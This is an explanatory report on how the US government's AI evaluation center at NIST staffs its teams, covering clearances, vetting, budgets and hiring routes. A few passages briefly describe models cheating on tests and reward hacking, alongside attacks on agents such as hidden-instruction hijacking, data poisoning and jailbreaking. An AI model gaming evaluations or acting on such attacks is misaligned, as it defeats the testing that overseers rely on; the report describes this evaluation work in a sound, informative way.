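# Security Clearances and Technical Hiring for US Government AI Evaluation Staff

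## What the evaluation staff do and how federal employment works

AI evaluation staff are the engineers and scientists who test AI models to find out what they can do and how they fail. Their best-known employer in the US federal government is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Center's staff mainly look for abilities that affect national security, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. They often test models before release.

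Such a unit is hard to staff. People who know how to test the newest models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them, and some own shares in those companies. Some of the work also involves classified information, which requires a security clearance, a government decision that a person may receive secrets up to a stated level. The hiring also takes place within a civil service whose basic rules Congress wrote long before the job of AI evaluator existed.

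### The Center's names and position

The Center has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, on President Joe Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute, according to The Daily Signal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It took its current name between mid-August and the end of September 2026. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) used the old name in a letter to Lutnick on August 13, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a web page last updated on September 30, uses the new one. "Super intelligence" in the new name just means artificial intelligence. It is President Donald Trump's preferred term, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A bill that cleared the House Science Committee in June would give the Center a fourth name,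 the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The Center formally reports directly to the NIST Director, but its line of command was shifting by late 2026. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November, ABC News reported that two former government officials had described a request for the Center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

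The Center cannot compel anyone to do anything. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its official tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and had just announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. But neither the companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to act on the results, a weakness that Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* focuses on.

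That leaves expertise as the Center's main asset. The think tank IFP argues that the government needs its own technical team because developers keep much of what they know secret from competitors, and the briefings officials get tend to be rare and sanitized. On that view, the Center has little to offer if it cannot recruit people who understand the models.

### The six teams and an evaluator's week

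NIST divides the Center's work among six teams. Cyber staff measure how well a model finds unknown flaws in software, writes exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) and automates other steps of an attack. Some tests run automatically, and in others a person works with the model. The Chem/Bio team does the equivalent for chemistry and biology, including models that predict or design biological molecules. It also builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale published a benchmark on chemistry risks, DualChem, in October 2026 through a partnership with the Center.

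Frontier Assessment has the broadest responsibilities. Its staff judge the general abilities of American and foreign models, work with developers on pre-release tests, and write memos and briefings for officials. They also work on methodological problems, such as how to give partial credit when a model gets halfway through a very hard task, or how to compare two models fairly when one costs much more to run.

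The Agent Security team studies how easily someone could attack or subvert an AI system, especially an agent, which is a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads (hijacking), tamper with the data a model learns from (poisoning), or word a request so that the model complies when it would normally refuse (jailbreaking). The team also examines reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task.

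Applied Systems studies AI in ordinary use, for instance by measuring how much faster people work with it. It also checks whether popular benchmarks measure what their makers intend. The Partnerships team manages the agreements with developers and universities and helps write voluntary guidelines and standards.

An evaluator's week can be inferred fairly directly from the task lists NIST publishes, though NIST does not publish timetables. Suppose a developer gives the Center early access to a model, and the cyber team wants to know whether the model can exploit software flaws. Staff first choose or write the test problems and build a sealed computing environment where the model can do no damage. They then run the model on each problem many times, because it may fail on one try and succeed on the next.

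They then score the attempts, sometimes using a second AI model as the judge. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting notice from December 2025, lists checking that practice among the Center's projects. Staff also read the logs, because the model may have cheated, a problem they have covered on the Center's research blog, or may have failed only because a tool in the test environment broke. They then write up estimates with error margins, brief officials, and often talk with the developer. Employees work in person, in Washington or downtown San Francisco, and must be US citizens.

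Much of the output never reaches the public. In its budget plans for fiscal 2027, NIST expected to publish four reports on frontier models at existing funding and eight with an increase. The administration then stopped the Center from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer. However, Khanna cites a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, by the Center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, that NIST did post. Researchers who build their reputations through papers would have to weigh these limits before applying.

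### Budget and headcount

Congress gave the Center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. Lawmakers had provided the same amount, "up to $10 million," to start the institute in 2024, FedScoop reported. A separate federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology awarded it another $10 million in 2024, according to the General Services Administration (GSA, 2024). Transformer describes the fund's money as a loan spread over two years and so puts the Center's resources for 2026 at about $15 million.

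ABC News puts the Center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, and Transformer puts it at a little over one-sixth. The estimates differ because ABC News counts $10 million and Transformer includes the loan, but both imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million.

An exact headcount is harder to find. The best official evidence is NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which lists 93 positions for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026. The Center is only part of that work, so it has at most 93 regular NIST positions. In mid-2026, Transformer wrote that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the Center, but gave no number for either.

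Judging from its budget, the Center has roughly 18 to 23 federal posts, not counting guest researchers, borrowed staff and anyone paid from the loan money. NIST counted $11 million as the Center's existing base and asked for $16 million more to add 34 posts. At that ratio, $11 million would support about 23 people. Dividing the 93 positions in proportion to funding gives about 18. The estimate could be off by a good deal.

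The 34 new posts would therefore probably more than double the Center's staff. Twenty-nine of them are technical, with titles such as AI evaluations scientist, research engineer and senior cyber offense specialist. NIST expected pay and benefits to take only about a third of the new money in the first year, with much of the rest going to contracts, outside services and equipment. The House bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that level insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew. As of September 30, none of the six teams was hiring.

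### How federal employment works

Most civilian jobs in the executive branch belong to the competitive service. To fill one, an agency normally announces the vacancy to the public, compares the applicants, gives preference to eligible military veterans and chooses from among the best qualified. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets most of the rules. The excepted service consists of jobs that Congress, the president or OPM has exempted from those procedures, which gives the agency more freedom in how it selects people. The Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) hire this way. Excepted-service employees do not ordinarily become eligible to move later into a competitive-service job without competing for it.

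The General Schedule, the standard pay scale for white-collar federal staff, has 15 grades with ten steps in each, plus an adjustment for local wages. An agency can hire through the competitive service and still use a different pay scale, as NIST does. Its pay bands are broad salary ranges that each cover one or more General Schedule grades.

Newcomers also tend to confuse three decisions about trust. Suitability, usually called "fitness" in the excepted service, is about whether a person's character and conduct make them fit for federal employment at all. A false statement on the application can disqualify a candidate even if the job involves no secrets. A security clearance is about whether the government can trust the person with classified information up to a certain level. Access is decided last, for a particular piece of information. Whoever controls that information must decide that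 the person needs it for official work, and the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

An evaluator with a high clearance who tests models' hacking skills may still have no right to open a classified file on nerve agents. An evaluator can be suitable for the job without any clearance and can test publicly available models. The distinction matters at the Center because its official task is to lead unclassified evaluations, while its partners in defense and intelligence hold much of the classified knowledge about the threats.

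### Other federal employers of evaluators

Those partners supply expertise that the Center could not afford to keep on its own staff. Before it was renamed, the Center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, which brings together specialists from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST, participants came from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

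The Energy Department's national laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons, and several also have strong groups in biology, chemistry and computing. Contractors run nearly all of the laboratories, so most of their scientists are not federal employees and are not covered by the hiring rules above. The defense and intelligence agencies have staff who already hold clearances and can compare a model's abilities with classified information about real adversaries. On the civilian side, GSA is working with the Center on ways to test AI products in the daily work of agencies that might buy them. This work requires evaluators, but they seldom need access to classified information.

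### The steps of a hire

Suppose NIST wants to hire a senior cyber offense specialist, one of the posts in its budget request. The steps below are in logical order. In practice, the financial and background checks often overlap, and they come after the candidate has accepted a tentative offer.

1. Define the job. The manager writes down the duties, and personnel specialists match them to an occupation and a pay level. The agency also makes a position designation, a formal rating of how much harm the job-holder could do, which fixes the type of background investigation. If the specialist will read intelligence reports on foreign hackers, the job needs a clearance, and the agency should settle that now.

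2. Choose a legal route. Open competition is the default. With direct-hire authority, NIST can appoint a qualified applicant without ranking the candidates or applying veterans' preference. It can offer a term appointment, which has a fixed end date, or use a special power to hire "critical technical experts" outside the normal appointment and pay rules.

3. Set pay. Personnel staff place the offer within the limits of the chosen route and pay band. A candidate with an offer from an AI company may well drop out at this point.

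4. Screen for conflicts of interest. Ethics officials examine the candidate's investments and relationships. Someone with shares in a developer may have to sell them (divestiture) or stay out of work that affects the company (recusal), and a cyber evaluator who must stay out of testing one of the main developers is much less useful to the team.

5. Vet the person. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most federal background investigations, and officials then decide on the candidate's eligibility, a stage known as adjudication.

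6. Start work. An agency can let someone begin before the full investigation ends, on the strength of an early, risk-based decision called a preliminary determination. The new specialist could then test models on unclassified problems from the first week, while the intelligence reports wait for the clearance.

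## Deciding which jobs need a clearance and who can hold one

The government gives clearances only to people whose jobs require them, so an agency first decides what level of clearance, if any, a job needs. Setting the level too low leaves the evaluator unable to read intelligence that the work depends on, while setting it too high rules out many of the people who know how to test AI models.

### How an agency rates a job

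Under the Department of Commerce's guidance page *Position Sensitivity*, the hiring manager rates the job's sensitivity using an online form, the Position Designation Tool. The human resources office then checks the rating.

OPM's *Position Designation Tool* sets out a four-step process. The manager first reads the written duties and judges how much damage the job-holder could do to national security. The second step covers public trust, meaning the harm that misconduct could do to the agency's work even where there are no secrets. In the third step, the manager adjusts that risk for the program's reach and for how closely an expert supervises the work, so an evaluator whose findings go straight to senior officials carries more risk than one whose team lead checks every run. The fourth step produces the designation.

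The national security scale has three levels, defined in part 1400 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Designation of National Security Positions*, 2015). Someone in a noncritical-sensitive job could cause significant or serious damage to national security. In a critical-sensitive job the potential damage is "exceptionally grave," and in a special-sensitive job it is "inestimable," which OPM explains as harm too severe to compute or measure. A job below these levels is non-sensitive.

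OPM's *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026) matches each designation with a minimum investigation and a questionnaire. The table adds the kinds of classified access that part 1400 assigns to each level.

| Designation | Classified access, if the job needs any | Investigation (older name) | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive, low risk | None | Low Tier (Tier 1) | SF 85 |
| Non-sensitive, moderate risk | None | Moderate Tier (Tier 2) | SF 85P |
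| Non-sensitive, high risk | None | High Tier (Tier 4) | SF 85P |
| Noncritical-sensitive, moderate risk | Confidential, Secret or L | Moderate Tier (Tier 3) | SF 86 |
| Noncritical-sensitive, high risk | Confidential, Secret or L | High Tier (Tier 5) | SF 86 |
| Critical-sensitive | Top Secret or Q | High Tier (Tier 5) | SF 86 |
| Special-sensitive | SCI and some special programs | High Tier (Tier 5) | SF 86 |

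Two sets of names are in use because agencies are partway through replacing five tiers with three. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency to investigate under the new standards, and the others are due to follow by the end of fiscal 2027, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting across the government, is also replacing the three forms with a single questionnaire.

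A job can be sensitive even if the person in it never sees classified information. Part 1400 counts as sensitive, for example, jobs whose holders could misuse dangerous germs and toxins on their own. The National Institutes of Health's *Position Designation Tool* tells managers to use the noncritical-sensitive rating for anyone who has access to such agents in a high-containment laboratory. Another clause of Part 1400 covers unlimited control over unclassified information, including companies' proprietary information, if its release could cause exceptionally grave damage. The regulation does not mention AI models, but an evaluator who controlled the files of a dangerous unreleased model might well fall under that clause, and would then go through the deepest investigation without receiving a clearance.

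OPM warns that rating every job high to be safe wastes money, and that rating a job too low creates risk. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study by the think tank LawAI of how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, puts the typical cost of a first Top Secret clearance at more than $5,000. High-tier investigations also take longer, averaging 82 days in spring 2026, compared with 57 for moderate-tier ones.

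The rating also affects how soon a recruit can start. The investigation must normally come before the appointment. In an emergency, an agency can waive this requirement for a noncritical-sensitive or critical-sensitive job. For a critical-sensitive job, the agency must record the emergency, show that the investigation has begun and have the FBI's fingerprint check on file. Part 1400 allows no waiver for a special-sensitive job.

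NIST therefore cannot place a new evaluator in a post that needs SCI access before the investigation is finished. It can look for someone whom another agency has already investigated, or it can start the person in a job that doesn't need SCI access and raise the job's designation later. OPM calls this change an upgrade, and it requires the deeper investigation at that point.

### What each clearance allows

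The government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its release could do. The evaluation tasks below are hypothetical examples.

A Secret clearance covers information whose release could cause serious damage. An evaluator might need one to compare a model's advice on making a toxin with a Secret assessment of what a terrorist group has already tried. Some employers outside government also want this level. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, put the label "Secret" on a listing for a job running the biological-risk work of its AI evaluation team.

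Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage if it got out. A cyber evaluator might need a Top Secret clearance to build a test around weaknesses that a Top Secret study found in a military network.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that agencies keep in separate, tightly controlled channels, often because it could reveal how they obtained it. It is not a fourth clearance level, but a person needs extra approval to see it. Job notices usually write a Top Secret clearance with SCI access as TS/SCI. An evaluator would need SCI access to compare a model's hacking methods with intercepted messages from a foreign hacking unit.

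The Energy Department has its own clearances, Q and L, mainly because federal law treats information about nuclear weapons and how nuclear material is made as a separate category. Part 1400 places Q alongside Top Secret, and L alongside Secret and Confidential. Someone checking whether a model had given correct advice on nuclear bomb design would need a Q clearance. An L might be enough to check a model's answers against less sensitive material, such as some details of how a site guards its nuclear stocks. The Center can turn to the department's laboratories for such tests.

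### Which evaluation work needs secrets

Most capability testing doesn't require a clearance. A cyber evaluator can give a model a copy of open-source software with known flaws, count how many the model finds and publish the rate. A biologist can score a model's answers against published papers. Building the test environment, reading the logs and calculating the margin of error don't require classified information either.

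Classified information is important for judging how much a model adds to what adversaries can already do. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in an hour. The exploit is alarming if foreign hackers have nothing like it, but much less so if they have used a better one for years. Only someone who has seen the intelligence can tell which is true. Intelligence also helps in choosing what to test, because an uncleared team may spend months on a method of attack that no adversary is pursuing.

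If a model's answer to a question about weapons goes beyond the published literature, an uncleared biologist may be unable to tell whether it is right. A cleared colleague may know, but could disclose a secret just by confirming the answer. They can write the questions together, but only the cleared colleague can finish the scoring.

### Clearance conditions in the Center's vacancies

Five job notices that NIST issued for the Center between October 2024 and May 2026 show which jobs have required a clearance in practice. The sixth row of the table is a job elsewhere in NIST, for comparison.

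| Job | Date of notice | Clearance condition | Main experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist, biosecurity team | October 2024 | None listed | Computational biology and specialized biological AI models |
| Evaluator of biological AI models | February 2026 | None listed | Research on biological AI models |
| Frontier assessment technical staff | February 2026 | None listed | Machine learning or software engineering |
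| Senior cyber offense specialist | February 2026 | Current TS/SCI | Offensive cyber work |
| Chemical-biological lead for language models | May 2026 | Current TS/SCI | Chemical-biological security evaluations of AI |
| NIST research security manager | Undated | Able to obtain and keep TS/SCI | Managing foreign-influence risks in research |

The cyber notice, NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026), was open for two weeks in February. Its clearance condition was a "selective placement factor," a requirement that applicants must meet to be considered. NIST explained that the duties required "immediate access to classified intelligence." The specialist would relate the models' abilities to the tactics of real adversaries and brief senior officials across the government.

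NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* repeats that condition and that reason word for word. The condition probably narrows the pool of candidates much more for this job than for the cyber job. The cyber job required experience in finding flaws, writing exploits or taking software apart, but not in machine learning. Military and intelligence agencies employ many people who do that work and already hold clearances. The biology lead needed at least a year's experience related to security evaluations of AI systems. People often do this new kind of work at companies, universities and nonprofits, where few of them are likely to have a current TS/SCI clearance.

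The word "current" could also exclude strong candidates. LawAI notes that contractors need a new clearance after more than 24 months without access to classified information. If NIST applied a similar limit, a former government hacker who had spent three years doing unclassified work at an AI company would fail the condition, even though their experience with both real attacks and the newest models might otherwise make them the best candidate.

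The other two notices from 2026, for NIST jobs evaluating biological AI models and doing frontier assessment, do not list a clearance among their conditions. Both list suitability for federal employment, drug testing and a confidential financial disclosure. They went up in early February, according to the job-listing site FreshGovJobs (2026). Both jobs involve national security, and the frontier assessment duties include helping other teams assess cyber, biological and chemical risks. NIST evidently does not demand a clearance from applicants just because a job involves national security.

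The lists of conditions in these two notices, for the biology and frontier assessment jobs, show only that applicants did not need to have a clearance already. NIST could still have required one after hiring, and the notices do not prove that the jobs were non-sensitive. USAJOBS, the federal hiring site, shows a job's clearance and sensitivity in a separate panel. For an unrelated job that NIST advertised until May 28, 2026, that panel listed "Not Required" and "Non-sensitive (NS)/Low Risk."

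The notices also don't show that the Center has tightened its rules over time. NIST's *Biologist Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) advertised a senior biosecurity role on specialized models that analyze or design biological molecules, with no clearance condition. The closest match in 2026, the February job on biological AI models, had no clearance condition either. The lead role of May 2026 had a strict one, but it is less similar to the 2024 job.

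For the research security manager, a senior post, NIST required only that the person be able to obtain and keep a TS/SCI clearance. People who have never held a clearance can therefore take the job, but they have to wait for one before doing the classified part. NIST could have set the same condition for the biology lead if most of the early work was unclassified.

### Citizenship and limited access

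Non-citizens face two barriers. The Center requires citizenship even for employees who never see classified information. The government also grants clearances only to citizens, so a non-citizen hired by another employer for evaluation work still cannot get one.

Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order on access to classified information, makes a narrow exception for non-citizens with special expertise. An agency with compelling reasons can give them limited access for a specific project, but only if investigators can examine the previous ten years of their lives. They cannot see anything that the United States would not release to their country of citizenship, so a British cryptographer might get useful access, but a Chinese machine-learning researcher would get very little. The exception does not help anyone become a Center employee, because the Center's own citizenship rule still applies.

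LawAI says that non-citizens make up a significant portion of AI experts in America, and that immigrants make up a large share of top talent. Immigrants who have become citizens can hold clearances, so the immigrant share of researchers overstates how many people the citizenship rule excludes. The loss of talent is probably still large. The citizenship rule also affects all of the Center's jobs, while the TS/SCI condition affects only some.

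### Foreign ties and past drug use

Citizens who need a clearance must also pass a review under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), in which the Director of National Intelligence sets out 13 guidelines on matters such as debt, crime, foreign ties and drug use. Adjudicators weigh the person's whole record, so a concern under one guideline is not automatically disqualifying.

Foreign influence is probably the guideline that delays clearances for the most AI researchers. A scientist who grew up in China and became a US citizen might have parents in Shanghai, part ownership of the family's apartment and old classmates at Chinese AI companies. Adjudicators would worry that the Chinese government could pressure her through her parents, threaten the property or use a classmate to approach her. They would also consider how often she contacts these people, how much the apartment is worth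 compared with her American assets and how deep her ties to the United States are.

The country matters too, and parents in Canada would usually cause less concern. She may well get the clearance in the end, but investigators have more to check, and a manager in a hurry may prefer a candidate with a simpler history.

The effect of past drug use on a clearance decision is less predictable. Most states have legalized marijuana for at least some purposes, and a few have legalized certain psychedelics, but federal adjudicators do not follow state law. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others disregard use that ended several years ago. Some agencies grant waivers for people they badly need, but without consistent standards. LawAI expects this to disqualify or discourage people from Silicon Valley in particular, where it says drug use is more common. Its evidence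 comes from interviews, which support the claim that standards are uneven but cannot show how many AI researchers agencies turn away.

Applicants for jobs that don't need a clearance are still screened for drug use. OPM's suitability factors include illegal drug use without evidence of rehabilitation, and all five of the Center's notices list drug testing. Foreign relatives, by contrast, are a central concern for a clearance but are not among OPM's suitability factors, so the scientist with parents in Shanghai would find it much easier to get a non-sensitive job.

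### Clearing everyone or running a mixed team

The argument for clearing every evaluator is that anyone could then take over an urgent test, read the relevant intelligence and brief officials on the result. This matters in a unit with perhaps 20 federal posts across six teams, where a team could have nobody able to read the reports while its one cleared specialist is on holiday. LawAI similarly argues that it is prudent to clear crisis responders in advance, because nobody can predict what information they will need.

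Rating every job special-sensitive would shrink the pool of candidates and lengthen the wait for each recruit who is not already cleared. The Center also could not do this just as a precaution, because a job's designation has to depend on its duties. It would have to give each evaluator real classified work, although the evaluations it leads are meant to be unclassified.

A team that mixes cleared and uncleared staff can hire more widely and faster, but some members will know things they can't tell the others. For example, a cleared cyber specialist may know that foreign hackers are studying a certain industrial control system. She can ask the team to test models against it, but she may not be able to say why. Her colleagues might then carefully test the wrong feature, and they can't question her reading of the intelligence. Managers can reduce the problem by asking the agency that owns the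 information for an unclassified version, or by having uncleared staff build and run the test and the specialist compare the results with the intelligence.

The mixed team looks like the better choice for the Center, and its notices suggest it has already chosen this approach. The Center still needs more than one cleared person on each of the cyber and chemical-biological teams, so that one absence doesn't cut a team off from the intelligence. For most of those posts, NIST could accept people who are able to obtain a clearance and start them on unclassified tests, keeping the "current TS/SCI" condition for jobs where someone must read intelligence in the first week.

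## Choosing a legal route for the appointment

Once a manager knows what a job requires, the remaining legal choices are how to select the person and how long the appointment will last. An agency can combine direct hire, which is a selection method, with a term appointment, which sets the length of service. It can also hire outside the competitive service, or bring someone in briefly as an expert or consultant.

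### Open competition and how long it takes

In ordinary competition, human resources staff check which applicants meet the minimum qualifications and assess those who do. The manager then chooses from a list of the better candidates (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*, 2025). NIST sets no fixed length for that list, but its staff must apply veterans' preference within groups of applicants of similar quality.

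An executive order of October 2025 requires each agency to have a strategic hiring committee that approves filling each vacancy. A manager who wants another evaluator now needs the committee's approval before advertising the job.

Federal agencies took an average of about 97 days to hire someone in fiscal 2021 and 101 days in fiscal 2023, according to OPM data in FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. MeriTalk gives the same 101 days for fiscal 2024. The latest figure is 87 days, from OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Starr gave it while announcing a memo that encourages agencies to use AI in hiring, which Robles (2026) covered at the end of August in *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*. The administration's target is 80 days. These averages cover all federal hires, including people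 hired through faster routes, so they are only a rough guide to how long open competition takes.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) reports that, on average, 55 of the 101 days passed between the manager's request and the candidate's acceptance of an offer, and the other 46 between acceptance and the first day at work. A faster way of selecting candidates can shorten only the first period. If an agency halved that period and changed nothing else, the total would fall to about 74 days.

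Agencies do not compare applicants carefully in the first stage, even though it is long. The Federation of American Scientists also found that in 90% of openly competitive announcements, agencies relied only on a self-rating questionnaire and a resume review by human resources staff. An applicant who modestly claims to be "proficient" in machine learning can easily lose to a weaker one who claims to be an expert.

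### Direct-hire authority

Section 3304(a)(3) of title 5 of the US Code lets an agency appoint any qualified applicant after public notice, on one of two grounds. The first is a severe shortage of candidates. Under the regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, such a shortage exists when an agency is struggling to find people with the necessary skills despite extensive recruitment, longer announcements and, where they apply, incentives such as recruitment bonuses.

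The second ground is a critical hiring need, which arises from an event such as a new law, a presidential directive or an emergency. NIST would have a shortage if it advertised for months, offered bonuses and still found hardly any biologists who had tested AI models. It could claim a critical need if Congress gave the Center 90 days to test a class of models, but it would also have to show that its other ways of hiring would not work.

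OPM decides whether either ground exists. It can act on an agency's request or on its own initiative, for one agency or for the whole government. OPM's guide for agencies, *Direct Hire Authority*, explains what a request must contain. To show a shortage, the agency documents facts such as the number of qualified applicants and the offers they declined, normally with figures from the past year. The agency can also cite a clearance requirement that makes the job hard to fill, which would help NIST with posts that require a current TS/SCI clearance.

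Several government-wide authorities already exist, so many agencies don't need to request one. One covers scientific and technical jobs at grades 11 to 15, including data science and mathematics. Another covers cybersecurity jobs at grades 12 to 15, and a third, from December 2023, covers AI jobs. All three run until the end of 2028 unless OPM ends them sooner. Since 2019, the heads of large departments have also been able to declare for themselves a shortage or critical need for information technology jobs.

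NIST has its own permanent direct-hire authority for most scientific and engineering jobs at pay band III and above, which corresponds to grades 11 to 15, according to Nextgov's *NIST Expands Hiring Authorities for Top-Level Tech Talent* (2019). OPM accepted in 1987 that all of NIST's scientific and engineering occupations at those levels were in short supply. NIST tested direct hire for them in 2011 and 2012, and the Commerce Department then made the authority permanent for most of them after consulting OPM, according to NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012). The permanent authority did not at first cover information technology management, the occupation in which NIST later advertised its frontier assessment job. NIST added it in April 2019 through a notice in the Federal Register (2019).

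Direct hire removes ranking, veterans' preference and the old "rule of three," under which managers had to choose from the top three names. The agency must still advertise on USAJOBS, check that the person meets the qualification standards and give priority to well-qualified displaced federal employees. NIST's applicants must also complete any required assessment. Background checks stay the same. OPM lets an agency complete a direct hire after the authority has expired if the written offer went out before then, partly because those checks can take a long time.

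### Term appointments

An agency can make a term appointment when it does not need the person's work permanently. The eCFR's *Temporary and Term Employment* lists project work and uncertain future funding among the acceptable reasons. Both plausibly apply to the Center, which has received part of its money as a loan. A term appointment usually lasts more than one year and at most four, but OPM can approve a longer term if the agency justifies it.

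Since January 2023, agencies have also been able to offer terms of up to ten years in scientific and technical occupations without OPM's approval. These occupations include computer science, information technology and biology, so the rule covers most of the Center's technical jobs. The agency must state the ten-year option in the vacancy announcement. It cannot use the rule later to extend a four-year term, as OPM explained in *Temporary and Term Employment* (2022).

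Four years often appeared to be too short. Agencies made 36,688 term appointments in the covered occupations over five years and extended more than a third of them past the four-year limit, according to Federal Times' *Temporary federal government STEM jobs can now last up to a decade* (2022). OPM also argued that longer terms would attract specialists who want to work on a project but do not want a government career.

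A term employee's job ends automatically on the last day of the term. The employee can apply for permanent federal jobs that are open to the public, but has no right to move into one without competing and generally cannot apply as an internal candidate. For shorter needs, an agency can make a temporary appointment of up to one year and extend it once, for a second year.

### Excepted-service and expert appointments

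Direct hire applies only to the competitive service. If a job does not suit ordinary examinations, an agency may be able to use Schedule A, a list of exceptions that OPM maintains. One exception allows emergency appointments of up to 60 days for anyone able to do the work. An agency might use it to bring in a specialist during a crisis, but 60 days is too short for most evaluation projects.

An agency can also appoint an outside expert or consultant for up to a year or for occasional days of work. LawAI considers this a promising way to reach people at AI companies, but notes that these appointees may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do. A consultant could advise the Center on how to design a test of a model's knowledge of nerve agents, but running the Center's usual tests every week would probably break this rule. Schedule A appointees can do a wider range of work.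 LawAI also wants OPM or Congress to create a special authority for AI security experts.

Neither route is reliably quick. LawAI estimates that even expedited appointments, including loans of staff from other institutions, routinely take three to six months, which is no faster than OPM's 87-day average for all federal hiring. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because LawAI is writing about scarce experts who often have conflicts of interest or need clearances.

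The table compares the routes. NIST's separate power to appoint critical technical experts is mainly useful for pay.

| Route | Speed | Length | Job protection | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Roughly the federal average of 87 days | Usually permanent | Strong after the first year | Lasting jobs with many suitable applicants |
| Direct hire | Faster selection, same vetting | Permanent, term or temporary | Depends on the length chosen | Scarce skills and urgent vacancies |
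| Term appointment | Depends on how the agency selects | Up to 4 years, or 10 in many technical jobs | Some after the first year, but none against the end of the term | Projects and uncertain budgets |
| Schedule A | Often three to six months | Varies, with 60 days for emergencies | Usually weak in the first year or two | Unusual jobs that ordinary examinations do not suit |
| Expert or consultant | Often three to six months | Up to a year, or occasional days | Very little | Specialist advice that staff cannot supply |

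### The frontier assessment vacancy

NIST combined these rules in its February 2026 notice for the Center's frontier assessment team. It used direct hire and cited a severe shortage of candidates, so it was probably relying on its own standing authority. It advertised the job at pay bands IV and V.

NIST limited resumes to two pages and warned that staff would ignore anything after the second. To get credit for a job, applicants had to give its dates and the hours they worked. An academic who sent the usual ten-page list of publications could lose credit for all their relevant experience.

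NIST also asked four essay questions, which the administration requires for most federal vacancies. One is about how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. NIST made the answers optional and did not score them. Applicants had to certify that they had not used a consultant or a large language model to write them.

NIST did not consider degrees when deciding whether an applicant qualified. It asked for at least one year of specialized experience. For band IV, that meant understanding machine learning or software engineering, doing technical AI research or building software, and working on a team's technical projects. Band V applicants also needed experience designing research methods or systems and leading technical teams. Unpaid work could count, so a self-taught programmer who had spent a year on a serious open-source project might qualify.

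Human resources staff were to pass everyone who met these minimum standards to the selecting official without ranking them. This avoids the problem of self-rated questionnaires but leaves the manager to compare the applicants, so if 200 people qualify, someone on a very small team has to read 200 resumes.

NIST said it could extend the appointment up to four years without further competition. This is the usual wording for a term appointment. The occupation was on OPM's list for ten-year terms, but NIST did not mention that option, so it cannot keep the recruit for ten years under that rule.

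Under the notice, NIST "may" also require a one-year trial period. At the end of it, the employee loses the job unless an official certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest." NIST may consider the employee's performance and conduct, the agency's needs and goals, and the efficiency of the federal service. Despite the word "may," the first year of any term appointment is probationary under the federal regulation. The main exception is for people whose earlier federal service counts toward that year, so a newcomer from industry should expect to serve a trial period.

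Under the certification rule, a probationary employee loses the job if managers do nothing, whereas under the older practice the employee stayed. An evaluator who starts in March 2027 could be out in March 2028 because an official forgot to sign a form or because the agency's priorities had changed. The risk is probably small for someone whose manager is paying attention, but a candidate who is giving up a secure job at an AI company, and perhaps moving to Washington, has reason to take it into account.

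### How each route can fail

Direct hire can produce a quick selection and then a long wait. Suppose NIST picks a cyber specialist in three weeks and the high-tier investigation takes the average 82 days. If the investigation had to finish first, the specialist would start after about 15 weeks, even with no other delay. Federal News Network's *Federal hiring reform will stall at the HR-Personnel Security handoff* (2026), a contractor's commentary, makes this point about hiring reform in general and calls for a single process from planning the job to the first day of work. The figures fit this diagnosis, since nearly half of the 101 days came after the candidate had accepted. The easiest remedy for the Center is to settle the position designation before advertising, so that vetting can begin as soon as someone accepts.

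Qualification rules can exclude the right person before a manager sees the application. NIST classified the frontier assessment job as information technology management, and the standard for that occupation requires experience that demonstrates "customer service" along with problem solving, attention to detail and oral communication. A researcher who studies how models deceive users may not think to describe that work as customer service. The staff who check eligibility may also not recognize building a test environment for AI agents as relevant experience. Applicants can ask them to reconsider, but many who have other offers will not bother.

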